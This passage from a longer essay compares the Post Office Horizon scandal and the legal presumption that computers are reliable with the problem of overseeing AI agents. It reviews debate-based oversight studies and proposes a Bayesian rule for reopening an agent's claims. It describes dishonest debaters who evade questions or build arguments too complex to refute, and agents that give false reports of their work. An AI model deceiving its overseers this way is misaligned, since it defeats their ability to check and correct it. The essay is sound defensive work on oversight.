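Accepting computer evidence by default went badly wrong in England and Wales. The previous rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, was stricter. It required anyone offering a computer record in a criminal case to show, usually by certificate, that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 because it thought the requirement was becoming impractical as computers grew more complex, and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by data entry mistakes.

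Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999. Courts then relied on an old common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. If a defendant produced such evidence, the prosecution had to prove that the computer was reliable. Draft Rule 901(c) divides the burdens in much the same way.

Around that time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system from the computer company Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. When a branch had less money than Horizon recorded, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference, and it treated many of these shortfalls as crimes. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions.

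The defendants had a strong motive to challenge Horizon but could rarely get the evidence they needed. They couldn't inspect Fujitsu's central records or its log of known errors, and few knew that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. Seema Misra's lawyers found a computer expert for her 2010 trial, but he never got all the data he wanted, and the jury convicted her of theft. Lee Castleton, whom the Post Office sued over a shortfall of about £25,000, could not afford a lawyer. He lost in 2007, and the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

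Many others pleaded guilty to avoid a more serious charge. Jo Hamilton admitted false accounting after the prosecution made clear that it would not accept a plea blaming the computer. Cases like hers contributed to the lack of successful challenges, which was therefore poor evidence that Horizon worked.

In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon software had created false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and had in effect reversed the burden of proof by making defendants prove that no money was missing. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

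The presumption let the Post Office begin each case without any evidence that Horizon worked, and required defendants to find the first evidence of a fault in records they could not see. But the presumption was not the only cause. The Post Office already had a duty to disclose what it knew, and a prosecutor that ignored this duty might also have found someone to sign a certificate under section 69.

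Marshall and colleagues (2020), in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence*, proposed that the party relying on a computer should first disclose its known errors, audits and security records. If these gave reason for doubt, that party would have to prove that the computer was reliable. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption that computers work correctly, which was then still the law. It suggested leaving routine evidence, such as breathalyser readings, out of any reform. It would therefore have to define which evidence is routine, a problem like the one that troubled the drafters of Rule 707.

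American courts may create a milder version of the same difficulty. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), the defendant claimed that AI had fabricated or altered wiretap recordings and asked to inspect the original recording equipment. The court refused, saying that the government could authenticate the recordings and that the defendant could make his arguments to the jury. Capra complains that this invites baseless arguments. Refusing inspection may also deny defendants the only way to get the evidence that draft Rule 901(c) would require. Courts can't order an expensive inspection every time someone is suspicious, but they could require routine disclosure of error logs and original files.

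### Using a second model as the challenger

An overseer usually has no opposing party, but can create one. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI models argue before a judge who knows less than they do. A typical version works like this:

1. The overseer poses a question with two possible answers.
2. Each model argues for one answer.
3. The models write opening arguments, then rebut each other for a few rounds.
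4. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, chooses an answer.
5. If the developer is training the debaters, the winner gets the reward.

Debate rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. It can also greatly reduce what the judge has to check. Suppose two models agree on the inputs to a calculation with 1,024 steps but disagree on the result. One asks the other for the value halfway through. If they agree on it, the error comes later; otherwise, it comes earlier. After ten such questions, only one step is in dispute, and the judge can check just that step.

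Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges could not read. AI judges chose the right one of two answers 76 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 48 percent without help. For human judges, the figures were 88 percent and 60 percent. The debaters could show the judges passages from the story, using the quotation checker described earlier, so part of the gain came from access to the text.

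Kenton and colleagues (2024) used a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* to compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. But debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could read something the judge could not. On mathematics, logic and other tasks without that gap, the results of debate compared with the judge alone were mixed.

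Training models to debate may help further. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that such training raised judges' accuracy by about four percentage points on a similar reading task. Training a lone consultant to be persuasive brought no such gain, which suggests that the benefit comes from having an opponent.

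The models in those studies are now well out of date, and the judges had no strong opinions about the stories. Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where people judged statements about COVID-19 and climate change. Their judgements were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single AI adviser, depending on the topic. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs the most and people with the most mistaken beliefs the least.

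### What debate lacks

Cross-examination lets a lawyer ask a witness about things that only the witness knows, and a judge can order the witness to answer. A debater is more like an opposing lawyer than a witness. It can attack the agent's reasoning, but it can't see what the agent did unless it can read the trace. It may also avoid an awkward question or change its position without saying so.

In *Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) suggested countering such evasion by letting a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no record of what was argued later, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. No court can do this with a human witness. Barnes and Christiano also found a harder problem. A dishonest debater can sometimes build an argument so complicated that its opponent knows the argument is wrong but can't find the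 mistake.

A second debater helps little if it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose an agent and a second model each miss 20 percent of faults. If their misses were independent, only 4 percent of faults would escape both. But if the second model misses 80 percent of the faults that the agent misses, 16 percent escape. When both miss a fault, the debater assigned to argue that one exists has to invent one, and when its argument fails, the judge may become more confident that the program is sound. An overseer should therefore measure how many of the agent's missed faults a challenger finds. Using a model from another developer may help, but only that measurement can show whether it does.

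Debating every claim would also create many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and that judges are right 88 percent of the time, whether a claim is correct or wrong. They would reject about 18 of the wrong claims, but also about 118 correct ones. The experiments don't show this problem because half the answers they offer are wrong. Debate is more useful once there is some reason to doubt a claim.

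### When to reopen a claim

An overseer can calculate how strong that reason needs to be. None of the legal or debate literature above proposes the following rule, which comes from the cost formula and Bayes' rule. Suppose a full inquiry costs *R* and always finds the truth, and an uncaught error costs *L*. As with ordinary reviews, an inquiry is worthwhile if the chance of an error is greater than *t* = *R*/*L*. If a share *e* of such claims are wrong to begin with, the overseer should reopen a claim when

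> λ > [t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − e) / e]

*λ* is the share of wrong claims that draw this kind of objection, divided by the share of correct claims that do. If an inquiry takes one hour, an error wastes ten hours and 2 percent of claims are wrong, *λ* must be greater than 5.4 for an inquiry to save time on average. The objection rates below are invented.

| Objection | Wrong claims that draw it | Correct claims that draw it | λ | Chance of error afterwards | Reopen? |
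|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Models make mistakes" | 100% | 100% | 1 | 2% | No |
| Doubts from an overcautious reviewer | 90% | 45% | 2 | 4% | No |
| Doubts from a selective reviewer | 60% | 5% | 12 | 20% | Yes |
| The record contradicts the claim | 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 86% | Yes |

The first objection has the same defect as the demonstration in *Peterson*, because it applies equally to every claim. The overseer can estimate the other ratios by giving reviewers a mix of correct claims and known errors.

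Draft Rule 901(c) sets a much higher bar, because the challenger's evidence must be enough for a reasonable person to find fabrication more likely than not. With a starting error rate of 2 percent, that would take a *λ* of about 49. A high bar makes sense in court, where a party may object just to cause delay or expense. An overseer who copied it would ignore the selective reviewer, even though one in five of that reviewer's objections is correct. If an error would waste more than 50 hours, the overseer should investigate even without an objection.

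In the example, the selective reviewer would object to 12 of the 20 wrong claims and 49 of the 980 correct ones. If the overseer settled those 61 objections by debate, with the same 88 percent accuracy, it would reject about 11 wrong claims and 6 correct ones. The other eight wrong claims would draw no objection, and the overseer would learn about them mainly through random audits.

Good reasons to reopen a claim are usually specific. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California case, one video's metadata listed an iPhone 6 as the recording device, but the plaintiffs' account required a much newer phone. Some judges in the federal survey said they would accept indirect evidence, such as a picture of someone in a place that person had never visited. A reviewer's feeling that something looks artificial is a poor reason on its own, given how badly people did in the 1,783-person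 study that Legal Theory Blog summarized.

For the coding agent's report, any of these should be enough:

- the code in the test record differs from the delivered code;
- a date makes the routine fail;
- another passage in the manual qualifies the quotation;
- the agent or its operator can't produce a record that should exist;
- another important claim from the same run turns out to be false.

A challenge made for the last reason should reopen the whole report. In *Mendones*, the judge suspected that other exhibits were fake but lacked the time, money or expertise to investigate them all, so dismissed the case as a sanction. An overseer can similarly reject a run and start again, which is often quicker than checking the rest of the report.

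Overseers should also assess weak complaints together. Suppose 1 in 1,000 branches would report an unexplained shortfall each year under a sound accounting system, and 3 in 1,000 under a faulty one. A single report has a *λ* of about 3, which is below the threshold in the example. But across 10,000 branches, a sound system would produce about 10 reports and a faulty one about 30. Receiving 30 independent reports is about 400,000 times as likely under a faulty system as under a sound one. The Post Office told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having problems, so they could not make this argument.

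Once the overseer reopens a claim, the agent should have to prove it, because the agent or its operator usually has the records. The agent should provide a new kind of support, such as a fresh test run instead of the old log. If it can't, the overseer should mark the claim as unproven, even if nobody has shown that it is false. The reviewer who noticed the missing time zones therefore only needed to point to the manual's different default for desktops. The agent should now run its routine on a desktop computer and show the result.
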